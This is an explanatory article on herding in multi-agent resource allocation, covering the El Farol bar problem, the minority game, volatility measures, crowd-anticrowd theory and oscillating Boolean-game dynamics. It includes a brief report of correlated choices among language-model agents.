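# Herding in multi-agent resource allocation: how crowds form, when they cause collapse, and how to prevent it

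## What herding on shared resources is and how it is measured

Herding on shared resources happens when many agents, each choosing for itself among several limited resources, pick the same few at the same time. An agent can be a person, a company or a computer program. Herding is a problem for roads, charging stations and servers because each works well up to some number of users and badly beyond it.

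Suppose 101 commuters choose between two roads into a city, A and B, each morning, and one evening they all hear that road A was nearly empty. If they all respond by taking road A the next morning, it jams and nobody uses road B. That evening they hear that road B was empty, and the jam moves there the following day. Each commuter's choice is sensible given the information, but the road jams because they all make the same choice. *The minority game* (Kets, 2007) uses two roads to show the reverse case as well: if every commuter believes that the others will take road A, none of them takes it, and the belief turns out to be false.

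*Controlling herding in minority game systems* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2015) describes how herding could do more harm than a traffic jam, which eventually clears. Most agents concentrate on a few resources and use them up, then shift together to another small set and use that up too, until the whole system breaks down. The paper's introduction presents this sequence as a possibility, but its simulations can't test it because they keep the capacity of every resource constant. They provide evidence about crowding, but other evidence is needed to show whether depletion and collapse follow.

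### Copying and reasoning alike

Agents can end up in one crowd without any of them imitating another, and it pays to keep that apart from imitation.

The economist Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, explains imitation with two restaurants that stand next to each other. A hundred people arrive one after another. They all know that restaurant A is the better one with probability 51 percent. Each also has a private hint, equally reliable for everyone, which may be wrong. Say that the first person's hint favours A and the other 99 hints favour B. The first person goes to A. The second sees this, infers a hint for A, and sets it against her own hint for B. If a hint is right with probability $q$, the odds that A is better are

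$$\frac{51}{49}\times\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{1-q}{q}=\frac{51}{49}.$$

The hints cancel, and she goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her own hint was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same problem. All 100 people eat at A, although 99 of the 100 hints point to B. Economists call this an information cascade.

The loss in this example comes from the 99 wasted hints, not from crowding, because restaurant A never fills up. Banerjee's remedy is therefore to make the second person act on her own hint. The third person would then have learned of it and gone to B, as would everyone after.

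The commuters, by contrast, set out at the same time without seeing one another's decisions, and each extra car makes the road worse. They share the same news and a way of drawing conclusions from it. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) recreated this situation with language-model agents, programs in which a large language model reads the situation and chooses the action. In each round, eleven agents simultaneously picked one of two sides. Each saw its own record and which side had won the last three rounds, but never another agent's choice. Copies of the stronger of the two models in the experiment still tended to choose the same side. In groups of two, three and six copies, the average correlation between two copies' choices was between 0.22 and 0.25, where 0 means independent choices and 1 means identical ones.

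This difference matters when trying to break up a crowd. Hiding agents' choices from one another stops a cascade but has no effect on agents who never saw those choices. Agents can also watch others without copying them. In Zhang and colleagues' model, each agent tends to choose the opposite of what most of its neighbours last chose. If 70 percent of them chose one resource, the agent picks the other with probability 0.7. The agents still swing back and forth in crowds because they react alike to similar surroundings. The literature uses "herding" for both copying and similar reasoning, but models of resource allocation mostly concern agents who reason alike.

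### The El Farol problem and the minority game

The standard puzzle is the El Farol problem, which *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) introduced and named after a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide independently whether to go to the bar, and the evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 go. They can't talk to each other beforehand, and they know only how many people came in past weeks.

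Arthur gave each simulated agent its own handful of simple rules for forecasting attendance at the bar and let it act on whichever had been most accurate so far. If 35 people came last week, one rule predicts 35 again, and another predicts 65, the mirror image around 50. An agent using the first rule goes to the bar, and one using the second stays home. Attendance fluctuated from week to week, but its average always settled at 60.

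*Shedding light on El Farol*, by Challet, Marsili and Ottino, showed that this average is mostly not a result of coordination. A predictor drawn at random from all possible ones recommends going about 60 percent of the time, because about 60 percent of the possible forecasts lie below the threshold. A hundred agents with such predictors therefore produce an average attendance of about 60 without learning anything. Keeping attendance close to 60 every week is harder, and the average doesn't show whether the agents manage it.

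Arthur left readers to consider what would happen if all the agents used the same predictor. If every agent sees the same history and applies the same rule without randomising, they all make the same choice, so attendance is either 100 or 0. When the rule forecasts a quiet evening, everyone comes, and when it forecasts a crowd, nobody comes, so the forecast is wrong either way. A cleverer rule does not help, because the result holds for any such rule. Chakraborti, Challet and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models*, conclude that differences between agents are necessary for efficient allocation in such settings.

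*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (Challet and Zhang, 1997) simplified the bar problem into the minority game, which is easier to analyse. In each round, an odd number $N$ of agents each choose side A or side B, and those on the less crowded side win a point. Agents are told only which side won, and they remember the last $M$ results. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for each of the $2^M$ possible sequences of $M$ results, so for $M=3$ it has eight rows. Each agent draws a few strategies at random at the start and keeps them. After every round, it adds a point to each of its strategies that would have picked the winning side, whether or not it used that strategy. It then plays the strategy with the most points in the next round.

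At most $(N-1)/2$ agents can win a round, and nobody wins if everyone chooses the same side. Challet and Zhang also tried a version that replaced the worst players with copies of the best player, with no variation between copies. Clones filled the population and the waste became very large, even though the clones' scores, and so their decisions, could still differ a little.

### What identical agents can do

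Agents that are alike and cannot communicate can still choose at random. One way to set their probabilities is to use an equilibrium, which is a set of choices, or of choice probabilities, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

Take the smallest minority game, with three agents, and suppose that two of them choose side A with probability $p$. The third wins on A only if both others choose B, which happens with probability $(1-p)^2$. It wins on B only if both choose A, with probability $p^2$. If one of these numbers were larger, the third agent would do best to choose that side every time. The others, being identical, would do the same, and all three would lose. Identical agents are therefore in equilibrium only if

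$$(1-p)^2=p^2,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p=\tfrac12 .$$

The same reasoning applies with $2k+1$ agents, where $X$ is the number of the other $2k$ agents who choose A. An agent wins by choosing A if $X\le k-1$ and by choosing B if $X\ge k+1$, and these two events must be equally likely. Raising $p$ makes the first less likely and the second more likely, so this holds for only one value of $p$, which by symmetry is again one half. Kets confirms that this is the only equilibrium in which all agents use the same probability.

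In the bar problem, agents also choose at random, but with uneven odds. Suppose the pleasure of going falls by the same amount with each extra guest and equals that of staying home when 60 people are there. If each of the 99 other agents goes with probability $p$, an agent who goes can expect an attendance of $1+99p$, including itself. It is indifferent between going and staying home when this equals 60, which gives $p=59/99$, or about 0.596. Chakraborti and colleagues give the simpler ratio of seats to people, 0.6, and the difference vanishes in a large population.

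In the minority game, three agents who flip coins all choose the same side a quarter of the time, so on average 0.75 of them win per round, when one could. The game also has equilibria that avoid this loss, in which exactly $k$ agents always choose one side and $k+1$ the other. There are six such arrangements for three agents and roughly $4\times10^{29}$ for 101 agents. Nothing distinguishes one arrangement as the one to play, so agents who cannot communicate have no way to coordinate on it. Attendance in Arthur's bar simulation also looks random, although the simulation contains no randomness once it starts. Zambrano (2004) modelled the simulation as a game, found only equilibria in which every agent randomises, and showed that Arthur's forecasting agents produce attendance figures distributed like those equilibria.

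### Measuring the crowd

A 50/50 coin flip is a natural baseline for measuring herding, because when identical agents choose independently at random in a single round of the minority game, no other probability produces more winners on average.

The attendance $A$ of a resource is the number of agents, out of $N$, that choose it in a given round. Its capacity $C$ is the number of agents it can serve in one round. An overload is a round in which $A$ exceeds $C$. In the minority game, each side has a capacity of $N/2$. With 101 agents that is 50.5, so a side is overloaded when 51 or more agents choose it.

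When $N$ agents flip fair coins, the variance of attendance is $N/4$. Relative volatility is the variance of attendance divided by this number, with the variance measured around capacity:

$$\text{relative volatility}=\frac{\langle (A-C)^2\rangle}{N/4},$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over rounds. A value of 1 means that the agents do no better or worse than chance, and a lower value means that they manage to spread out. Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, found minority-game populations on both sides of that line, depending on how many past results the agents remember.

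A trap awaits anyone who compares papers. Savit and colleagues count heads, as do Hart, Jefferies and colleagues, in *Crowd-anticrowd model of the Minority Game*, and Zhang and colleagues. Chakraborti and colleagues and Chong and colleagues instead score each choice as $+1$ or $-1$ and add up the scores. Many papers of both kinds write $A$ for the result. Call the sum of scores the net vote $D$. If $A$ agents choose $+1$ and $N-A$ choose $-1$, then

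$$D=A-(N-A)=2A-N=2\left(A-\tfrac N2\right).$$

The net vote is twice the deviation of attendance from an even split, so its variance is four times as large. If agents choose by coin flip, the variance is $N$ for the net vote and $N/4$ for attendance. Many papers plot "variance divided by $N$", which for coin flips is 1 if the paper uses net votes and 0.25 if it uses attendance. A reader who mistakes one convention for the other will misjudge a system's variance by a factor of four. Relative volatility is the same under both conventions.

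If $N=101$ agents choose sides by coin flip, attendance on one side has a variance of 25.25 and a standard deviation of about 5 agents. If they all pick the same side, attendance is 101 or 0, which is 50.5 from the mean. Squaring that gives 2,550.25, and dividing by 25.25 gives a relative volatility of 101. Counting in net votes gives the same result, $101^2/101 = 101$. In general, the worst possible relative volatility equals the number of agents.

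Besides being convenient, squaring the net vote gives the group's total loss in the version of the game that theorists prefer. In that version, an agent's payoff is $-1$ times its own vote ($+1$ or $-1$) times the net vote, so it loses more the larger the majority it belongs to. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that the payoffs of all agents add up to $-D^2$, so the total loss is exactly the squared net vote. Under Challet and Zhang's original rule, which gives each winner one point, the loss grows with the deviation itself, not its square.

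### Two ways to split the variance

Suppose everyone picks side A in every round. Attendance never changes, and a statistics package asked for its variance will return zero. This is why the deviation must run from capacity and not from the average. Zhang and colleagues make the distinction explicit. Write $\bar A$ for average attendance. Then

$$\langle (A-C)^2\rangle=\langle (A-\bar A)^2\rangle+(\bar A-C)^2 .$$

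The cross term is zero because deviations from an average sum to zero. The first term on the right measures how much attendance fluctuates from round to round, and the second measures its steady offset from capacity. For 101 agents, the two can combine as follows.

| Behaviour of 101 agents | Fluctuation | Squared offset | Relative volatility | Average winners per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on A, 51 on B, every round | 0 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 50 |
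| Independent fair coin flips | 25.25 | 0 | 1 | 46.5 |
| 60 on A, 41 on B, every round | 0 | 90.25 | 3.6 | 41 |
| Everyone on A, every round | 0 | 2,550.25 | 101 | 0 |
| Everyone switches side together, every round | 2,550.25 | 0 | 101 | 0 |

Separating offset from fluctuation matters because they need different remedies. An offset means that the agents choose one resource too often on average, perhaps because they misjudge its capacity, and correcting that bias can remove it. Reducing fluctuation around the right average requires making the agents' choices less correlated.

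How far they move in step is the subject of the second split. The net vote is a sum of individual scores $a_i$, each $+1$ or $-1$. Squaring the sum gives a term for each agent, which is always 1, and a term for each ordered pair of different agents:

$$\langle D^2\rangle=N+\sum_{i\neq j}\langle a_i a_j\rangle .$$

Two agents who always agree contribute $+1$ each time their pair appears, two who always disagree contribute $-1$, and two independent coin-flippers contribute nothing. If each agent uses both sides equally often, the average product $\langle a_i a_j\rangle$ is simply the correlation between the two agents. If some lean permanently to one side, the sum also picks up the steady offset. Divide by $N$ and write $\bar\rho$ for the average over all pairs:

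$$\text{relative volatility}=1+(N-1)\,\bar\rho .$$

This is probably the most useful formula in the subject for judging a real system. For instance, it reproduces the results of Chong and colleagues. When all eleven of their agents ran the stronger model, the average correlation was 0.16, so the formula gives $1+10\times0.16=2.6$, and they measured 2.59.

Because of the factor $N-1$, a correlation that is nearly undetectable in any single pair of agents can make herding dangerous at scale. An average correlation of 0.01 doubles the volatility with 101 agents, and raises relative volatility to 11 with 1,001 agents and to 101 with 10,001.

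The correlation may also be confined to one part of the population. Suppose 21 of the 101 agents form a bloc, a group whose choices are nearly identical, while the other 80 flip their own coins. If the bloc follows a single shared coin, its $21\times20=420$ ordered pairs each contribute 1, and relative volatility is $1+420/101$, or about 5.2. A bloc of about one fifth of the agents therefore makes the whole system about five times as volatile as it would be if all agents chose independently. Hart and colleagues apply the same accounting to each strategy. They subtract the number of agents who follow its exact opposite (the "anticrowd") from the number who follow it (the "crowd"), and find that only the difference adds to the variance.

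Testing at one size is therefore not enough. Relative volatility stays near 1 for any number of independent agents, but it grows in proportion to $N$ if a fixed fraction of the agents moves as a bloc. Running the same system with 100 and then 1,000 agents will usually distinguish the two cases, but a small pilot alone may not.

### What volatility misses

Relative volatility does not distinguish unused capacity from overload. Challet and colleagues note that the distance between attendance and capacity measures waste of either kind. If Arthur's bar has a capacity of 60, the average squared deviation is 100 whether 50 people come every week, 70 come every week, or attendance alternates between 50 and 70. Yet the bar is never overloaded in the first case, always overloaded in the second, and overloaded half the time in the third. Overloads need to be counted separately because a server running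 ten requests above its limit may drop requests or crash, while one running ten below wastes some electricity.

How often crowds cause overloads also depends on spare capacity. The minority game has none, so every crowd on one side is an overload. If each side has room for 60 of the 101 agents, coin flips overload one of them in about one round in twenty. With 1,001 agents and room for 600 on each side, relative volatility is still 1, but overloads occur less than once in a billion rounds, because chance fluctuations shrink relative to the population as it grows. The same relative volatility can therefore describe a system with occasional overloads or one with almost none.

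The baseline variance of $N/4$ assumes that agents choose at random between two equal resources, so it needs adjusting when resources differ in size or number. If each of $N$ agents independently chooses a resource of capacity $C$ with probability $C/N$, the variance of its attendance is $N\cdot\frac CN\left(1-\frac CN\right)$. This gives 24 for the bar, close to the 25 given by $N/4$. For one of ten equal charging stations shared by 101 cars, it gives 9.1, so dividing by $N/4$ would understate herding by a factor of almost three.

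Volatility also doesn't measure how wins are distributed among agents. In the first row of the table, the split is as even as it can be with 101 agents, but the same 50 win every time and the other 51 never do. Whitehead's *The El Farol Bar Problem Revisited* (2008) finds that agents using reinforcement learning, which repeat choices that have worked, eventually split into those that always go to the bar and those that almost never do. Challet and Zhang saw the gap between their best and worst players widen steadily over time. A designer who has promised every user a fair share needs to track each agent's win rate separately.

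The most serious omission is lasting damage. An average over rounds ignores their order, so ten overloads in a row count the same as ten scattered over a year. The last two rows of the table both have a relative volatility of 101, but in the first of them one side takes the full load every round, while in the second each side gets every other round to recover. This difference hardly matters for a road, but it could decide whether a battery, a well or a fishery survives. The basic models cannot show this because their resources do not wear out. *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* compares the bar to a market in which a fixed number of units goes on sale every day, and the bar has the same number of seats each Thursday, however crowded it was the week before.

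## Why agents with similar strategies crowd together

Relative volatility measures crowding but does not explain it. The minority game is useful for studying the cause because its agents often crowd far more than they would if they chose by flipping coins, even though they hold different strategies and never see one another's choices. They share only a short public record of which side won.

### Three rounds of the game

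Researchers call each possible sequence of the last $M$ results a history. If $M=1$, the only histories are "A won last" and "B won last", and only four strategies exist:

| Strategy | Choice after A won | Choice after B won |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A |
| Always B | B | B |
| Repeat | A | B |
| Switch | B | A |

Suppose five agents each hold two strategies. Agents 1 and 2 both hold Always A and Always B, agent 3 holds Repeat and Switch, agent 4 holds Always A and Switch, and agent 5 holds Repeat and Always B. All scores start at zero, and an agent whose strategies are tied flips a coin between them. In the first round, A counts as the previous winner.

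In round 1, each agent's two strategies give different choices after a win for A, so all five agents flip coins. Suppose two choose A and three choose B. A wins, so the strategies Always A and Repeat each gain a point.

In round 2, the last winner is again A. Each agent holds exactly one of the two strategies that scored in round 1 and plays it, so all five choose A and lose. Always B and Switch each gain a point, and all four strategies are tied again.

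In round 3, the last winner is B. Agent 4 goes to A because both of its strategies choose A after a win for B, agent 5 goes to B because both of its strategies choose B, and the other three flip coins. This gives a split of two against three three-quarters of the time.

The crowd in round 2 formed without any copying. One result raised the scores of half the strategies, and every agent happened to hold one of them. In a large population with randomly drawn strategies, a quarter of the agents hold two strategies that choose A after a given history, a quarter hold two that choose B, and half hold one of each. If A won the last time this history appeared, and each agent's strategies otherwise have equal scores, every agent with one of each now chooses A. About 75 percent of the population therefore chooses A, as Savit and colleagues point out. B then wins, which evens out the scores, and the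 next time the same history appears the agents split roughly at random.

In *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games*, Manuca, Li and colleagues observed this two-step cycle in a simulation with 101 agents and $M=2$. Large swings in attendance came at every second appearance of a history. In *The Full Strategy Minority Game*, Acosta, Caridi and colleagues (2011) proved that the cycle never breaks in a version of the game with exactly one agent for each possible pair of strategies.

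In this setting, herding also gets worse when each agent has more strategies to choose from. When Manuca and colleagues gave each agent only one strategy, volatility stayed near chance, because agents with no alternative cannot react to a result. If every agent holds every strategy, they can all find the one that has just done best, so the whole population joins the same side at each second appearance of a history. Relative volatility is then $(N+1)/2$, or 51 for 101 agents.

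### The number of histories per agent

Savit and colleagues ran the game with two strategies per agent, populations from 11 to 1,001 and many values of $M$. When they plotted volatility against the ratio $2^M/N$, the number of histories per agent, the results fell on nearly a single curve. Volatility is far above chance when the ratio is small, falls below chance at intermediate ratios and rises back towards chance when the ratio is large.

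Crowds shrink as the ratio rises because more rounds pass before the same history returns. In the five-agent example, a single point decided what everyone did. With 64 histories, the many rounds in between may have put an agent's two strategies several points apart, so one extra point no longer changes which one leads.

Acosta and colleagues put numbers on this. Let $u$ be the number of histories whose latest point the opposite result has not yet cancelled, including the present one. When a crowd forms, the share of agents on the favoured side exceeds the share on the other by

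$$\frac{1}{4^{u}}\binom{2u}{u}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi u}} .$$

The excess is 50 percentage points for $u=1$ (the 75/25 split), 27 for $u=4$, and 10 for $u=32$. Among 101 coin-flippers, the two sides also typically differ by about 10 points, so at $u=32$ the crowd is no larger than chance alone would produce.

If the histories arrive in random order, about half of them are uncancelled at any time, and the formula leads to

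$$\text{relative volatility}\approx 1+\frac{N}{\pi\,2^M}.$$

A population of 1,001 agents with $M=3$ and one of 4,001 with $M=5$ have almost the same ratio, 0.008, so both should have a relative volatility near 40. The formula never gives a value below 1, so it applies only well to the left of the dip.

Savit and colleagues first put the bottom of the dip near a ratio of 0.5 histories per agent. That estimate was rough because $M$ is a whole number, and raising it by one doubles the number of histories. Manuca and colleagues filled the gaps by merging some pairs of histories, and moved the estimate to about 0.35. *Minority games with finite score memory* and *Replica symmetry breaking in the minority game* both give a critical ratio of 0.3374, based on mathematical solutions for very large populations. This corresponds to about 34 histories for 101 agents and 3,374 for 10,001. To stay at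 this ratio, agents need to remember only one more result each time the population doubles.

The critical ratio also depends on how many strategies each agent holds. According to *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, it is approximately 0.66 less than half that number, so it rises from 0.34 with two strategies to 1.34 with four. The dip also becomes shallower as agents hold more strategies, as Manuca and colleagues found, and it disappears when each agent holds very many.

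### What changes at the critical ratio

Below the critical ratio, if $M$ stays fixed, the typical deviation from an even split grows in proportion to $N$. Above it, the deviation grows only with $\sqrt N$, as it does for independent agents. Relative volatility therefore rises with the population below the critical ratio and stays roughly constant above it.

The usefulness of the public record also depends on the agents' memory length, $M$. In games with 101 agents and $M=4$, Manuca and colleagues found that A and B won equally often after each of the 16 histories. The record contained no information that an agent with that memory could use, and no agent won more than half the time. At $M=6$ and above, one side won more often after some histories, and some agents won more than half the time.

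The lack of usable patterns here results from crowding. Each time a given history recurs, A and B take turns winning because the crowd keeps choosing the wrong side. A designer who checked only whether the winning side was predictable would miss this problem and might mistake the lack of patterns for good coordination.

*Modeling Market Mechanism with Minority Game* explains the threshold by comparing the number of agents free to switch strategies with the number of histories. A history gives no hint only if the average net vote after it is zero, so each history sets one condition. Agents help to meet these conditions by dividing their time between their two strategies. Above the critical ratio of histories to agents, some agents are frozen, meaning that they settle on one strategy and never switch. At the critical ratio, the number of agents still free to switch equals the number of histories.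 Since this ratio is 0.34, about two thirds of the agents are frozen at that point. Below it, the frozen share drops abruptly to zero, according to *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game*. The free agents then outnumber the conditions and can meet them in many ways, some with small swings in the vote and others with large ones.

Below the critical ratio, Manuca and colleagues saw volatility vary widely between runs that differed only in which strategies the agents had drawn. Close to the threshold, some runs were volatile and others quiet, so a single quiet simulation is weak evidence that a system is safe.

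### Crowds and anticrowds

The two-step cycle shows when a crowd forms. *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Collective Dynamics in Competitive, Multi-Agent Populations and Networks* (Johnson and Hui, 2003) calculates the crowd's size from the number of agents using each strategy.

For $M=2$ there are four histories, and a strategy lists one choice for each, such as AABB. Sixteen strategies are possible, but many are nearly the same. Johnson and Hui keep eight of them, in four pairs of opposites: AAAA and BBBB, AABB and BBAA, ABAB and BABA, ABBA and BAAB. Two strategies from different pairs agree after exactly two of the four histories. If all histories are equally common, agents using those two strategies agree as often as they disagree, so their choices are uncorrelated.

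Write $n_R$ for the size of the crowd using strategy $R$ and $n_{\bar R}$ for the size of its anticrowd. The two groups always vote against each other, so together they add either $n_R-n_{\bar R}$ or its negative to the net vote $D$. When $D$ is squared and averaged over rounds, the products of different pairs cancel out. What remains is

$$\langle D^2\rangle=\sum_{\text{pairs}}\left(n_R-n_{\bar R}\right)^2 .$$

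Dividing by $N$ gives the relative volatility.

To find the size of each group, rank the eight strategies by score. An agent that has drawn two at random plays the one ranked $K$ only if it holds that strategy and nothing better. This happens with probability

$$\left(\frac{9-K}{8}\right)^2-\left(\frac{8-K}{8}\right)^2=\frac{17-2K}{64}.$$

The opposite of the best strategy always ranks last, because it scores exactly when the best one does not. For the same reason, the opposite of the second-best strategy ranks seventh, and so on. The groups below assume 64 agents, so that each group size is a whole number.

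| Ranks of the two opposites | Crowd | Anticrowd | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 8 | 15 | 1 | 14 | 196 |
| 2 and 7 | 13 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 and 6 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| 4 and 5 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| All pairs | 48 | 16 | | 336 |

The relative volatility is $336/64=5.25$. More than half of it comes from the top strategy, which only 15 of the 64 agents use, because almost no one plays its opposite. With 128 agents, every group doubles in size and the squared difference between each pair of opposing groups quadruples, so relative volatility doubles to 10.5. With 64 agents and $M=3$, the agents are spread over twice as many strategies, and relative volatility falls to about 2.7.

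For two strategies per agent, the general result is approximately $N/(3\cdot2^M)$, which again depends on the ratio of histories to agents. The calculation also shows why $2^M$ matters rather than the number of possible strategies, which is far larger. For $M=8$, about $10^{77}$ strategies exist, but a set built like the eight above has only 512.

If strategies greatly outnumber agents, nearly every strategy in use has one user and no anticrowd. Each agent then adds 1 to the sum, so the total is $N$, the same as if every agent chose by coin flip. A population can do better than chance only if agents using opposite strategies at the same time offset one another, as they do in the dip.

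Johnson and Hui note that their figure is an approximate upper bound because it ignores ties. When agents break ties by coin flip, some move from popular strategies to less popular ones. If popularity had nothing to do with score, the variance would be half as large, or about 2.6 in the example. Acosta and colleagues counted uncancelled histories instead of users and got a crowd term of $N/(\pi\,2^M)$, which is within 5 percent of Johnson and Hui's general result. Both calculations assume that agents draw their strategies evenly from the whole range. If a few strategies are more common than the rest, as they would be among agents with the same training, the differences between crowds and anticrowds can be much larger.

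### Does the content of the signal matter?

In the minority game, agents can crowd together when they respond to the same information, even if that information isn't the game's real history. Cavagna showed this in *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game* by giving all agents the same random string of $M$ results in each round. Agents used the string to look up their choices, and scoring worked as before. With 101 agents, volatility was the same as with real histories at every memory length, including those where it falls below the level produced by random choice. When Cavagna instead gave each agent its own random history, coordination and crowding both vanished, and the population behaved as if every agent were choosing at random.

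The histories therefore act as a shared signal, whether or not they are true. Any other public signal that agents use to look up a choice, such as a weather report or the time of day, could have the same effect.

Later work found limits to this result on both sides of the critical ratio. In *Memory Is Relevant In The Symmetric Phase Of The Minority Game*, Ho, Man and colleagues simulated up to 3,232 agents and found that real histories cause higher volatility than random ones when the ratio is below about 0.2. The gap widens as the population grows, which is why simulations with 101 agents missed it. Real histories tend to recur in an order that levels all the strategies' scores every $2^{M+1}$ rounds, so agents remain ready to switch. Random histories let the scores drift apart, so more agents stay with one strategy. Above the critical ratio, Challet and Marsili found in *Relevance of memory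 in Minority Games* that real histories produce lower volatility than random ones, because some real histories come up more often than others, which reduces the effective number of histories.

The order in which signals arrive can matter more than whether they are true. Acosta and colleagues solved a version of their model in which the histories follow one another in a fixed cycle, and checked the solution against simulations with 4,001 agents. With 256 histories, their formula gives a crowd term about three times as large as with random order. In a fixed cycle, nearly all the scores are tied at regular intervals, and a single point then decides many agents' choices at once. A signal that repeats on a schedule could therefore cause worse crowding than an irregular one.

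### The effect of starting preferences

In the standard game, every strategy starts with a score of zero. Wong, Lim and Gao, in *Effects of Diversity on Multi-agent Systems*, gave each agent a random head start for one strategy or the other. Below the critical ratio, volatility fell sharply as the head starts became more varied. Over a wide range, doubling the total number of head-start points per agent halved the variance. Above the critical ratio, the head starts made no difference.

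An agent changes its choice only when its two strategies have nearly equal scores. If agents with the same two strategies start with different preferences between them, they reach that point at different times, so fewer of them switch together. *Effects of payoff functions and preference distributions in an adaptive population* (Yang, Ting and Wong, 2007) likewise describes more agents adapting together as their preferences become more alike. *Non-equilibrium statistical mechanics of Minority Games* reports evidence that the highly volatile state exists only if the starting preferences are below a critical size.

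A low ratio of histories to agents therefore makes crowding possible but not certain. A restart that wipes every agent's scores could make a system less stable, because it returns all agents to the uniform starting point.

Uniform starting scores can cause crowds even without history. Chakraborti and colleagues review a simpler game in which each agent keeps one running score for side A and becomes more likely to choose A as that score rises. A learning rate $\Gamma$ sets how strongly the agent reacts to the score. If all agents start with the same score and $\Gamma$ is below 2, the population does about as well as if the agents flipped coins. When $\Gamma$ is above 2, each correction overshoots, a fixed share of agents reacts to every random fluctuation, and relative volatility grows in proportion to $N$. More varied starting scores raise this threshold.

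### When capacity is not half of demand

In *Phase Structure of Resource Allocation Games*, Savit, Brueckner and colleagues varied the minority game's fixed capacity. Agents chose between two suppliers whose combined capacity could be above or below the number of agents. An agent won a point if its supplier was not overloaded, and the public record showed which suppliers had been overloaded.

If demand is close to total capacity, the game behaves much like the minority game. With 203 agents and a total capacity of 200, exactly one supplier was overloaded in about 90 percent of rounds, and the overload alternated between the two. With 209 agents, an increase of 3 percent, both suppliers were overloaded in every round of the example shown. If capacity is well above demand, both suppliers usually have room.

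The change from one regime to the other can depend on chance. With a capacity of 200 and agents that remembered eight rounds, at some population sizes between 201 and 214, some runs behaved like the minority game while others with the same settings had both suppliers overloaded, and no runs fell in between. This split appeared only when the number of histories per agent was above roughly one third, the critical ratio of the standard game.

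Attendance is often steadier in the permanently overloaded state, even though that state is worse. For agents with long memories, the variance of attendance around its own average was half the coin-flip value in that state and equal to the coin-flip value in the other runs.

### What to check in a real system

Designers can't use the standard game's critical ratio of 0.34 as a safety limit, because the game assigns strategies at random and real systems do not. The game is still useful for choosing what to measure: the number of shared signals, the number of distinct strategies in use and the number of agents.

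Only situations that lead agents to choose differently count as signals. Suppose an app tells 1,000 cars whether each of two charging stations is free or busy. The app has only four possible messages, so the ratio of signals to agents is 0.004. If the cars behaved like the agents in the game, the formula for random histories would put relative volatility at about 80. Adding a temperature reading to the app would not reduce volatility if no car used it.

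A designer can count strategies by testing every agent on each possible signal and recording its choices. Agents whose choices all match form one crowd, and agents that always choose the opposite form its anticrowd. If all 1,000 cars run the same software without randomness and start from the same state, they have only one strategy, however much information the signal carries. Agents that learn need retesting during operation, because they may hold different strategies and still end up playing the same one. Nobody assigns language-model agents their strategies, so testing is the only way to find out how many there are.

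Tests should use as many agents as are planned for full operation, since a small pilot can miss herding. They also require several runs with different starting conditions, because results vary most where crowding is worst.

A designer can also use Cavagna's experiment to find out why agents are crowding, by giving each agent its own random signal in place of the shared one and measuring volatility again. If volatility falls to about 1, the shared signal was causing the crowding. If it stays high, the agents themselves lean the same way whatever signal they receive.

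## Why crowds swing from one resource to another

Agents in the standard minority game crowd together because they respond to the same public record. Crowds also form without such a record, when each agent sees only what some others chose in the last round. These crowds tend to overload one resource in one round and another in the next.

### Avoiding the neighbours' last choice

In the Boolean game, an agent chooses side A with a probability equal to the share of its neighbours that last chose B. *Controlling collective dynamics in complex, minority-game resource-allocation systems* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2013) analyses this game under the mean-field assumption that every agent's neighbours are a fair sample of the whole population.

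If a share $x_t$ of the agents chose A in round $t$, each agent now chooses A with probability $1-x_t$, so the expected share in the next round is $x_{t+1}=1-x_t$. Subtracting one half from both sides gives the deviation from an even split:

$$x_{t+1}-\tfrac12=-\left(x_t-\tfrac12\right).$$

The deviation from an even split changes sign every round and keeps its size. If 360 of 600 agents use resource A in one round, about 240 will use it the next round and about 360 the round after.

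### How a small imbalance becomes a complete one

The equation gives only the average attendance. Since the agents choose independently, actual attendance $A_{t+1}$ is a binomial draw, like the number of heads in $N$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $1-A_t/N$. With 360 of 600 agents on A, the next attendance has a mean of 240 and a standard deviation of 12. If it happens to be 228, the imbalance grows from 60 to 72. The next round then starts from 72, and nothing in the rule brings the imbalance back to 60 or to zero.

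How far this goes can be derived from the rule, assuming that every agent samples the whole population, that all agents choose simultaneously and that all are free to move. Let $Y_t$ be the number of agents on A in even-numbered rounds and the number on B in odd-numbered rounds. This relabelling removes the flip, and what remains is

$$Y_{t+1}\sim\text{Binomial}\left(N,\;Y_t/N\right).$$

Geneticists call this the Wright–Fisher model of genetic drift. In that model, each of $N$ gene copies in a new generation descends from a randomly chosen copy in the previous one. Even if neither of two gene variants has an advantage, one eventually takes over by chance.

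The link to genetics makes sense because agents that try to avoid one another's roads end up copying one another's timing. Choosing A with a probability equal to the share of neighbours on B is the same as picking one neighbour at random and doing the opposite of what it last did. Suppose the neighbour took road A on Monday and, like most of the crowd, will take B on Tuesday. An agent that avoids the neighbour's Monday road also takes B on Tuesday, so its timing matches the neighbour's.

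The share $y=Y/N$ changes each round by a random amount with mean zero and variance $y(1-y)/N$. For large $N$, the expected number of rounds $T(y)$ until everyone is on the same timetable therefore satisfies

$$\frac{y(1-y)}{2N}\,T''(y)=-1,\qquad T(0)=T(1)=0,$$

and the solution is

$$T(y)=-2N\left[y\ln y+(1-y)\ln(1-y)\right].$$

Starting from an even split, the expected time until all $N$ agents move together is $2N\ln 2$, or about $1.4N$ rounds. After that, everyone chooses A in one round and B in the next, forever. Zhang and colleagues call this an absorbing state because the population cannot leave it. Its relative volatility is $N$, the worst possible value. For 600 agents, the expected time is about 830 rounds, and in their 10,000-round simulations with that many agents, attendance did swing between 0 and 600.

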